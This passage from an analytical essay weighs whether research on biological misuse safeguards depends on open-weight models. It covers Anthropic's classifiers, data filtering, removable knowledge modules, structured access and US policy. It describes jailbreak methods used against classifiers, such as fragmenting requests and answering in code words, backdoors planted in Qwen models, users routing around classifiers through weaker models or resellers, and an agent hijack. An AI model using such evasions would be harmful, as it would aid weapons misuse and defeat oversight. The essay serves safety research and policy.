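The half of the experiment that tests unlearning and tamper resistance is much cheaper, because researchers can start from models that others have trained. Canale, working independently, planted a backdoor (a hidden trigger for unwanted behavior) in Qwen2.5 models at five sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Training aimed at the known trigger removed the backdoor with 128 to 256 examples. Safety training without knowledge of the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. The same approach would work for RMU or TAR, as long as someone publishes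 a family of models that differ mainly in size. Researchers can check the curve only up to the largest model in the family, so access to a bigger model would help this experiment.

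## What have closed labs achieved without open weights?

Closed labs can test a safeguard on the frontier systems they sell, so they don't have to guess whether results from small models will carry over. If they have built good biological safeguards using only their own models, that counts against the claim that progress depends on open weights. Anthropic has published enough about its safeguards to test that claim.

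### Written rules and two filters

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. A novice trying to make a weapon would need many reliable answers, so a trick that works only once is much less useful. The researchers built the safeguard in four steps:

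1. Write a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. The rules on chemical weapons allow explaining high-school chemistry and forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals.
2. Have a model without refusal training write questions in every category, with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Multiply these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks. Have a model invent further attacks.
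4. Fine-tune one language model to judge prompts and another to judge answers.

The second classifier estimates, after each token, whether the complete answer will be harmful, and cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new training examples.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. After more than 3,000 hours by the researchers' estimate, no submitted jailbreak had got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical as a product.

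A later version, with rules on chemical weapons only, was more practical. It blocked 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. However, people spent those 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, so the results don't show that one system was both practical and able to withstand determined attackers.

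Sharma and colleagues argue that even partial protection could greatly reduce the help an attacker gets. Their most successful red-teamer obtained fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of a project, the chance of getting one at all ten steps is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

The researchers call this an illustration, and it depends on the steps being independent. In practice, a trick that works at one step may work at the next, and an attacker can look up a missing answer elsewhere.

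### A cheaper second version

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request across harmless-looking text and have the model reassemble it, or have the model answer in code words that looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt. Such attacks made the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The researchers worried that other attacks would reduce the model's capability less.

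They replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with its prompt. This took 50% more compute, so they chose to screen most of the traffic with a linear probe, which reuses the activations the model has already computed. By their estimate, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion operations.

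In the final system, the probe watches every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The table compares four designs. A serious jailbreak here is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Cost relative to the first | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
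|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and the bounties partway through the series. Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two designs, but expert testers outside the program found some for the third, using automated tools and considerable effort.

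Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But the first design refused only 0.073% in their tests, so the new design explains little of that improvement. Scientists may also face a higher refusal rate than the average. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, and the 2025 version had also refused noticeably more harmless chemistry questions.

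Anthropic fine-tuned its own models to serve as classifiers, used them to guard its other models, and paid outsiders to attack the guarded models through prompts. This work is the strongest evidence that a company can make progress without open weights. It does little to protect open-weight models, because their users can leave the classifiers out.

### Removing weapons knowledge from the training data

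Anthropic has also worked on building safeguards into the weights. In August 2025, the month *Deep Ignorance* appeared, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) described pairs of models trained with and without documents about CBRN weapons.

They compared six ways of finding such documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a set of rules, did best on a test set of model-written documents, scoring 0.96 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Running it on the whole training collection would have cost too much, so the researchers used a much smaller fine-tuned classifier, which scored 0.94. They also tried having Claude recheck whatever the small classifier flagged, but models trained on data filtered this way answered dangerous questions slightly *better* than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers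 suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents in their test set, which would make synthetic documents alone a poor basis for choosing a filter.

With the small classifier alone, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because guessing scores 25%, the researchers describe this as a 33% reduction:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

Scores on general knowledge, science and code didn't fall significantly. But Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, so it had little measurable knowledge to lose. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored above 50% on the biology questions. Chen and colleagues described their model's size only as "medium". They left fine-tuning attacks to future work and pointed to *Deep Ignorance* for evidence on whether filtering survives them. *Deep Ignorance*, whose models are public,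 therefore provided more informative evidence about filtering than a frontier company published.

### Knowledge in removable parts

Any filter misses some documents, so *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) studies how to confine the unwanted knowledge to a chosen part of the weights during training. The developer can then delete that part.

The research firm AE Studio developed the idea further with Anthropic. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call their method gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). It works like this:

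1. Before training, add a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer for each sensitive subject.
2. On general text, train the general weights as usual. Sometimes switch on a random module too, so that the model learns to work with or without it.
3. On virology text, use both the general weights and the virology module to make predictions. Always update the module, but update the general weights only some of the time.
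4. After training, delete the virology module or leave it in, depending on who will use the model.

Each of these layers computes

output = E_core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …

Here h is the input to the layer, E_core is the general part, E₁ and E₂ are modules, and each m is 1 if its module is switched on and 0 if not. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model from a single training run, while filtering would require a developer to train 16 models.

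The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting a module removed the ability to predict text on its subject nearly as well as filtering that text out of the training data. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing subjects. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering, while a model that had gone through unlearning recovered almost completely. When labels were missing from half the training data, GRAM removed knowledge better than filtering.

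The fine-tuning attack used only about 0.5 million tokens, while the attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge. They also trained models at seven sizes, up to 5 billion parameters, and found that with the module removed, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on virology. But absolute ability is what matters to an attacker, and they note that the larger models were still better at virology than the smaller ones.

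Outsiders could repeat this work. The training text came from public collections, the code is public, and at about 20 tokens per parameter the largest model needed roughly

6 × 5 billion × 100 billion = 3 × 10²¹ operations

That is about an eighth of the compute for one *Deep Ignorance* model, or perhaps $4,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. So this isn't frontier-scale research, even though a closed lab was involved. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that nobody has tried the method at frontier scale and that the tests measured only how well the models predict text. The company has not used GRAM in any Claude product and isn't sure it ever will.

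The method could be more useful to developers who release weights than to those who don't. A developer could delete the virology module, publish the rest, and offer the full model to vetted laboratories through a service. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei cited this research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

### What a company can see on its own service

A closed developer can also study how people use its model, which experiments on downloaded weights cannot show. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company believes no private firm had published such evidence before.

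The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

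In the other cases, the classifiers gave uneven protection:

- A researcher planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. The classifiers on stronger models blocked such work, so all of it took place on two weaker ones, where Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical.
- A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. This took about an hour, and the classifiers didn't block it.
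- Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins largely unhindered, because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. These findings are better evidence that such institutions want access to Claude than that Claude has brought anyone closer to a weapon.

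The cases also show how much a company can miss. Some of the traffic ran through services that keep no record of what users write. The platform in the first case sent more permissive models the prompts that Claude would refuse, and Anthropic couldn't monitor them there. In another case, about electronic warfare, the user ran a second model on an internal network alongside Claude. A company that monitors one closed service therefore learns little about what the same people do with a model on their own machines.

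Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably distinguish good intentions from bad ones in expert biology, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programs for trusted users. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also vet users for advanced access, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. Restrictions on other users can be broad. For example, Anthropic's Fable model passes most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8. A safeguard researcher studying what Fable knows about virology would face the same restriction.

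### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can test the classifiers by attacking them. The UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and the research group FAR.AI red-teamed versions of Anthropic's system. But outsiders can't measure how often the system refuses ordinary users, because only Anthropic has access to their traffic. Sharma and colleagues also left out some details of the method for security reasons.

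Anthropic found and published weaknesses in its first design, so a company can correct its claims without open weights. But Anthropic chose when to look and what to publish. Łucki and colleagues refuted the claims about RMU without needing its developers' cooperation, because they could download the model.

Data filtering is harder to check. *Deep Ignorance* describes its filter in detail, including the word count at which a document goes to the classifier. Biderman, whose group helped run that project, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies could do the same work, "and who knows if they do it". She called them "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, which Fortune attributes to competition and worries about copyright. As with unlearning, a closed model's low score on virology questions wouldn't show whether the company had used the technique.

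The misuse report requires the most trust from readers. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and in most cases the exact biological agents, partly to protect the scientists. That is reasonable, but it means nobody outside the company can judge whether the research was as worrying, or Claude's help as limited, as Anthropic thought. Publishing Claude's weights wouldn't solve this, because the evidence is in private conversations.

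### Borrowing in both directions

Closed labs have both drawn on open research and contributed to it. Bengio and colleagues write that companies with closed models frequently adopt techniques and safeguards developed on open-weight models, and that improvements in closed systems often inform open work. They cite no source for either claim, but each has at least one documented example.

Anthropic's filtering experiment drew on open research. Chen and colleagues explain their decision to filter partly by citing work by Łucki and colleagues and by Deeb and Roger that used open models to show that unlearning leaves knowledge behind. Chen's team also measured its results with the public WMDP questions.

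OpenAI developed filters for CBRN material while building its closed model GPT-4o, then reused them on the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss, according to the gpt-oss model card quoted by Fortune. Everyone who downloads gpt-oss gets whatever protection that filtering provides, though outsiders can't inspect the filters.

The Anthropic example doesn't prove that the company needed open models, since it could have run the same relearning attacks on Claude and reached the same conclusion about unlearning. But outsiders did that work first and published it, so Anthropic could start from their results. They mainly attacked models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which suggests that closed labs could keep using outside research like this even if no new frontier weights were released, as long as researchers still had reasonably capable open models to attack.

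## Can controlled access replace open weights for researchers?

A closed developer could let selected researchers check its claims on its own machines without publishing the weights. If this structured access works well enough, the research argument for open weights becomes much weaker.

### Lending a model instead of giving it away

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the fact that a model is both a file and a tool. Anyone who has the file can copy, change and share it, while someone who can only use the tool is limited to the uses its owner allows.

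A model's owner needs two sets of controls. The first, use controls, governs who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer worried about amateur medical diagnosis could vet its users instead of removing medical text from the training data. The second, modification and reproduction controls, stops users from getting around those rules by altering the model or building their own version.

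Shevlane argues that, unlike controlled access, choosing which information to publish can't allow good uses of a model while preventing bad ones, because a user who knows enough to run the model for good purposes can also run it for bad ones. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code that produces its replies, because the replies were often offensive. Users either couldn't get any text out of it or found substitute code online and got a working chatbot.

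Shevlane proposed letting outside safety researchers upload a program that analyzes a model's internals. The developer would run it and send back the results. He also imagined a shared platform that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may do what with each model.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic service, is a little like that platform. It lets researchers read and change the internals of very large models on shared computers, which saves a university from buying dozens of GPUs. But it depends on open-weight models and gives no access to closed ones.

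### What researchers need from a closed model

Bucknall and Trager used their interviews to list the features a research API should have. It should provide output probabilities, allow fine-tuning and document how the fine-tuning works, offer models of several sizes, and keep old versions available so that others can repeat an experiment. The developer should also disclose more about how it trained each model. Eight of the 12 interviewees complained that this kind of information was missing. In one published case, a researcher attributed a model's behavior to training on human feedback, then learned that the model had never had that training.

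Casper and colleagues explain in a 2024 paper why access to prompts and outputs alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor with only this access can't test a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* puts more value on ordinary query access, arguing that it is the minimum for an informative audit, that its results reflect how the system really behaves, and that deeper access brings more risk. This argument fits jailbreak testing, which measures what an attacker can get out of the finished product. It doesn't help much with unlearning, because a model can give the same answers whether knowledge has been removed or only suppressed.

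### What a researcher can get in late 2026

Several forms of controlled access already exist. The table shows what each offers to someone who studies biological safeguards.

| Form of access | What it permits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher accounts | Cheaper use of the ordinary service | The internals stay closed |
| Fine-tuning services | Training on uploaded examples | The company can screen uploads, limit the settings and leave out its best models |
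| Trusted-access programs for biology | Advanced biological abilities for vetted users | They serve people who do biology, not people who attack safeguards |
| Government testing | Early versions of new models | Only the institutes' own teams take part |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems, documents and staff | The company picks a handful of people |

Researcher accounts have mainly made models less expensive to use. In 2023, OpenAI's program subsidized use of its models, but Bucknall and Trager doubted that the subsidy was always enough for an academic group that needs thousands of samples.

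Trusted-access programs are a poor fit for safeguard research. The Irish Times reports that Amodei wants them to build on the protocols that pharmaceutical companies already use for dangerous material. That makes sense for a vaccine developer, but a computer scientist testing whether a safeguard can be removed has no such protocols and would need to modify the model rather than just prompt it.

Government testing has the longest record. In 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes published their first joint test of a model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they examined before its release, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The model did worse than human experts on biological research questions, but sometimes outperformed them when it could use bioinformatics tools. Jailbreaks also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

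OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint red-teaming of the company's biological safeguards with the US and UK governments. It gives more detail on a security test of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The American institute, CAISI, found two flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker, then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent and took control in about half of its attempts. This is good evidence that controlled access can uncover serious problems. But OpenAI takes part voluntarily, and academics can't participate unless they join or advise one of the institutes.

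RAND and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, also work together to evaluate models before release. RAND's *Canary* says that the project will share its methods and results with other researchers, and that most of its money comes from a philanthropic fund rather than from AI companies. It reports no results yet and doesn't give the terms for access to the models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

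The largest change came in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. In September, Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

Anthropic has started to give outside evaluators controlled access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. The team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk but can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public without revealing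 what they cover.

The terms for biosecurity are much weaker. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and SecureBio, the nonprofit behind *ABC-Bench*, is in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. Such a review can find gaps in the company's reasoning, but it falls far short of the freedom to retrain the model and test the results.

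OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The four organizations can see some of what OpenAI's own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In their first projects, they are studying whether models work against their developers and whether anyone would notice, and none of these projects is about biological misuse.

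Critics say OpenAI's arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo has a team of six for four months. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it can publish unfavorable findings but can't report what employees said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that assessors can't access OpenAI's internal messages and must involve the company before any substantive talk with employees it hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

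### A university group tests an unlearned model

Suppose a company announces that it has unlearned dangerous virology from its best model. A university group remembers that ten harmless passages undid RMU, and wants to know whether this unlearning survives fine-tuning. It would need:

1. The model that customers use, and the version from just before unlearning. Without the earlier version, nobody can say how much knowledge there was to recover.
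2. Both versions without classifiers or refusals.
3. Unscreened fine-tuning, with a free choice of data and learning rate, and a promise that the company won't repeat the unlearning afterwards.
4. Activations and gradients, if the group also wants to erase directions inside the model or train with its own loss.
5. Enough time and computing power for many attempts.

Charnock and colleagues would classify the second item as black-box access, the fine-tuning as grey-box access, and the fourth item as white-box access. The group therefore needs far more than an ordinary account, even for the simplest form of the test.

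The time matters too. Say the group tries three sets of training text, six learning rates and five random seeds on both versions:

3 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 180 runs

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as suitable for most outside evaluations. On that schedule, the group would have to complete nine runs a day. If it got only a week, as the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, it would have to complete 36 runs each working day and would have no time to fix mistakes.

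Several people could stop the study for understandable reasons. If the attack worked, the group would have restored a frontier model's knowledge of dangerous virology, and the company's security staff would want to control who could query the model.

| Stage | Who must agree | How the study could stall |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The company | It prefers another project or a better-known evaluator |
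| Contract | Lawyers for the company and the university | The university refuses to let a company approve its publications |
| Fine-tuning | The company's security staff | Filters block the training papers, or the service allows only preset learning rates |
| Testing | The engineers who run the model | The company replaces the model halfway through |
| Publication | The company, if it applies its strictest terms | Redactions remove the details that another group would need |

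Under terms like SecureBio's, the group would need permission to publish anything. Under terms like METR's, it could report that the unlearning had failed but might have to leave out how. The training data and settings that restored the knowledge are the most useful part of the result for other researchers, but Charnock and colleagues warn that such details could help an attacker if they leaked. A doctoral student would take a considerable risk by building a thesis on research done under such terms.

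Casper and colleagues describe a design that would ease the security problem. The company gives researchers full access to a mock model, which they use to write their test, and then runs the finished test on the real model. In this case, the group would send in its 180 runs and get back only scores, so it would never hold the restored model.

But attacks often fail until someone looks at what went wrong and changes the method, as happened with TAR. The group would need to go back and forth with the company many times and trust the scores it received. It would also need a good mock model. The obvious choice is a capable open-weight one, so this form of controlled access works best when open weights are also available.

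Łucki and colleagues, who could simply download the RMU model, faced none of this.

### Who chooses the critics?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters threatens the evaluators' independence. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

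The company also has power over the employees who talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is right, that fear would make it harder for evaluators to learn things they don't know to ask about.

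Someone other than the company could choose which researchers get access. Bucknall and Trager suggest a board independent of the company's own research, and Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) asks policymakers to set up an independently mediated program. Shevlane points out that governments could require a minimum level of outside access. An independent board would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but it would still have to decide what counts as research and whom to trust. An unaffiliated researcher, as Arditi was, might do badly under almost any formal criteria.

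A company can also withdraw access. Shevlane considers this an advantage of structured access because a developer can shut out a user who turns out to be dangerous, but the developer can also shut out a researcher whose results embarrass it. Mozilla therefore recommends that developers adopt safe harbor policies, which are promises not to punish people who test a system in good faith and report what they find. It also wants researchers to have a fast way to appeal when a company blocks their accounts.

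This protection matters in biosecurity because someone testing a safeguard sends the same prompts as someone trying to get past it. The protection would make jailbreak research on closed models safer for researchers, but it wouldn't help the university group, whose problem is getting access to the model.

Secure facilities could make room for more people. Casper and colleagues suggest hosting auditors on the developer's premises, where they could work directly with the weights but not take them away. They compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts from about 80 countries. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, offers a way to match each kind of access to its security risks and recommends time limits on access. These precautions are sensible and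 address much of the worry about leaks. But nuclear inspectors work under international agreements, while AI companies still decide for themselves how many outsiders to admit, and METR's team at Anthropic has six people.

Independent replication is harder to arrange. A company could keep a frozen copy of a model so that a second group can repeat the first group's attack, and Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access for this reason. But the company would have to keep an outdated model running for people who may be trying to disprove its claims, and both groups would depend on the company to confirm that they had tested the same weights.

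Comparisons between companies may be the hardest. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR also keeps the team evaluating Anthropic's models separate from its other staff. Both measures protect trade secrets, but they make it harder for researchers to check whether a weakness in one company's model appears in other companies' models, as Arditi and colleagues could with open models.

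## How have governments weighed the research benefits of open weights?

AI companies decide how much outsiders can learn about closed models, but a government could require them to let outsiders learn more. A government could also forbid developers to release weights, but it would need some idea of how much research would be lost. The US government came closest to working this out in 2024.

### The 2024 US review

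In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful AI models with widely available weights, then report on their risks and benefits and recommend the best policy. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, drew on 332 public comments and two public events for its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

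NTIA left out models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Most experiments on unlearning and tampering used smaller models, such as Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B, so a restriction with the same cutoff would have barely affected those experiments. But NTIA also recognized that size is a poor guide to ability, since Llama 3 8B outperformed Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. A restriction based on ability could cover small models too.

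NTIA set out to count only marginal risks and benefits, which had to meet three conditions:

1. They differ from those of closed models.
2. They are greater than those of other technology, such as search engines, or of smaller AI models.
3. They come from future releases, over and above what models already in circulation provide.

Applied to research, this amounts to

marginal benefit = research possible with the next release − research possible without it

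The second term includes everything researchers can do with older open models and access to closed ones. NTIA didn't estimate either term. It acknowledged that most of the evidence came from models already released, and that this evidence gave little support for conclusions about future ones.

### The evidence on safety research

NTIA argued that public weights help safety research because universities, nonprofits and individuals can take part without building a model. It cited six papers on topics including watermarks, erasing concepts from a model's activations, and jailbreaks found by computation. The papers show that such research exists, but not how much of it depended on public weights, and none was about biology. NTIA also credited Llama 2 with enabling research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, while noting that OpenAI, a closed developer, had introduced the technique.

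Its boldest claim was that access to weights is "necessary for most useful testing of foundation models". The supporting note quotes an earlier NTIA report on the importance of independent audits, but the quotation doesn't establish that auditors need the weights. The claim also conflicts with the 2024 audit paper by Casper and colleagues, who argue that outsiders could run any procedure on a model without receiving a copy.

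NTIA was more cautious about AI research in general, warning that the net benefit might be limited because researchers also need computing power and training data. The filtering experiments, for example, could not have been done with weights alone. NTIA also said that reliance on open models could weaken the incentive to pay for expensive research.

### The evidence on biological risk

NTIA said public weights might make biological weapons easier to develop because more people can use and modify the model, and they can share altered copies without the developer knowing. But the agency concluded that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with such weapons than the internet did.

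The main study NTIA cited in this part of the review was RAND's 2024 comparison of planning teams, which didn't cover models altered to remove their refusals. NTIA did acknowledge that earlier tests might not cover every open model, and that it was unclear how the risk from retraining an open model compared with that from jailbreaking a closed one.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave a more concrete example in a comment quoted in the notes. Less than a month after the release of Evo, the predecessor of the DNA model Evo 2, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect people but aren't known to cause disease. The case showed how quickly other people can add to the training data a developer chose. Evo's 7 billion parameters put it below NTIA's cutoff, but NTIA said that sufficiently capable biological design tools deserved attention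 at any size.

NTIA discussed research on misuse safeguards mostly as part of the risks of open weights. It cited work on cheaply removing Llama 2's refusals, and the WMDP paper when it suggested that developers might weaken dangerous knowledge before releasing a model. It added that nobody yet understood how well different safeguards worked. Researchers had done this work on open weights, but NTIA didn't list it among the benefits. Later that year, outside researchers attacked RMU, the WMDP paper's method for weakening dangerous knowledge, and produced the kind of evidence that a government considering this safeguard would want.

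NTIA also recognized that research on open weights can help attackers, since some jailbreaks carry over to closed models.

### Why NTIA chose to wait

NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting future models. One reason it gave for not restricting them now was that a ban would "limit the crucial evidence-gathering" needed to judge the risks, so it valued research partly as a source of information for policymakers.

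NTIA acknowledged that if the government waited, evidence for a restriction might emerge only after the dangerous weights were public. It therefore proposed using closed models as an early warning and measuring how long open models take to catch up, a delay it called the "policymaking runway". Most commenters who gave an overall estimate put this delay between six months and a year and a half.

NTIA considered some substitutes for open weights. It wanted independent researchers to have access to certain closed models, and it listed controlled access as one way to restrict a release. But it didn't estimate how much of the research lost to restrictions this access could replace. It also warned that restrictions could slow work on safety and interpretability, and suggested that narrow restrictions might have fewer drawbacks than broad ones.

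An NTIA appendix uses a grid to illustrate how officials might respond to the risk of AI-assisted weapons, based on how much training a person would still need with the model's help and how hard the materials are to get. If an average person could make a weapon with materials from a heavily regulated supplier, the only option in the grid is to restrict models. The suggested response is to do nothing if making the weapon would take someone with a specialized doctorate. The grid doesn't include the effect on research, although NTIA wrote elsewhere that officials should consider benefits when setting thresholds.

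### Later assessments

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open models and called them essential for academic research, which often needs a model's weights and training data. But the plan didn't measure this benefit or single out research on safeguards. Much of its argument concerned business use and American influence abroad. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says that Washington sees advanced open-weight models as geostrategically valuable, while governments have largely failed to address the risks.

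The UK AI Security Institute has used open models in its own work. Its researchers helped run *Deep Ignorance*, contributed to the tampering tests by Che and colleagues, and worked on Maiwald and colleagues' protein models. The institute presumably expected to learn something from these projects, since it put staff and computing time into them, but its involvement isn't an official estimate of the benefit. None of the three projects tested a language or protein model with more than 8 billion parameters. The two filtering projects, *Deep Ignorance* and the protein work, made opposite decisions about publishing their models, so the institute's researchers seem to judge releases case by case.

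Governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report from a group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The summary of the 2026 edition says open-weight models have significant research and commercial benefits, especially for people with fewer resources, but are hard to monitor, have safeguards that are easy to remove, and can't be recalled once released. The summary gives no figure for the research benefit and doesn't separate safeguard research from other research.

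The Singapore government organized the other exercise, a meeting in May 2026. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the results as the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies. Its summary mentions open models' "unique benefits for research and customization" but doesn't say how large they are. It puts open models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, which suggests a shorter lag than the commenters described in 2024, although the estimates may not measure the same thing.

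Bengio and colleagues are much more specific about safeguards. They describe careful filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. They also want better methods for unlearning that survives retraining, and pre-release tests that deliberately retrain the model for harm. They present this research as a response to the risks of open weights, not as a benefit of releasing them. They also call for secure access for independent evaluators, though mainly to check whether models hide their abilities during tests.

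Their agreement with the research on open-weight safeguards isn't fully independent evidence, because Stephen Casper, one of the three lead writers, also led much of that research.

### Washington turns to Chinese models

In July 2026, the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shifted the American debate towards models from China. Senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The Commerce Department had already drafted rules on Chinese open models by the summer of 2025, according to an Axios report described in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. The White House preferred bans on particular models to a blanket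 ban, according to Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

Companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta objected, partly through a joint letter that Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The administration then focused on making American open models more competitive. By mid-October it had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, the main US trade blacklist, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

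In these accounts, officials worried about stolen technology, hidden security flaws and competition with China, and the companies replied that open models speed up innovation and cyber defense. The accounts include nothing about biological misuse or the research on preventing it. This gap is notable because much of the research on tampering and model size used Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

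### A testing program without open weights

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary program for companies to submit their most advanced models for government review. The White House explained the testing framework to industry in a closed meeting on August 4. People familiar with the meeting said the framework exempted Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

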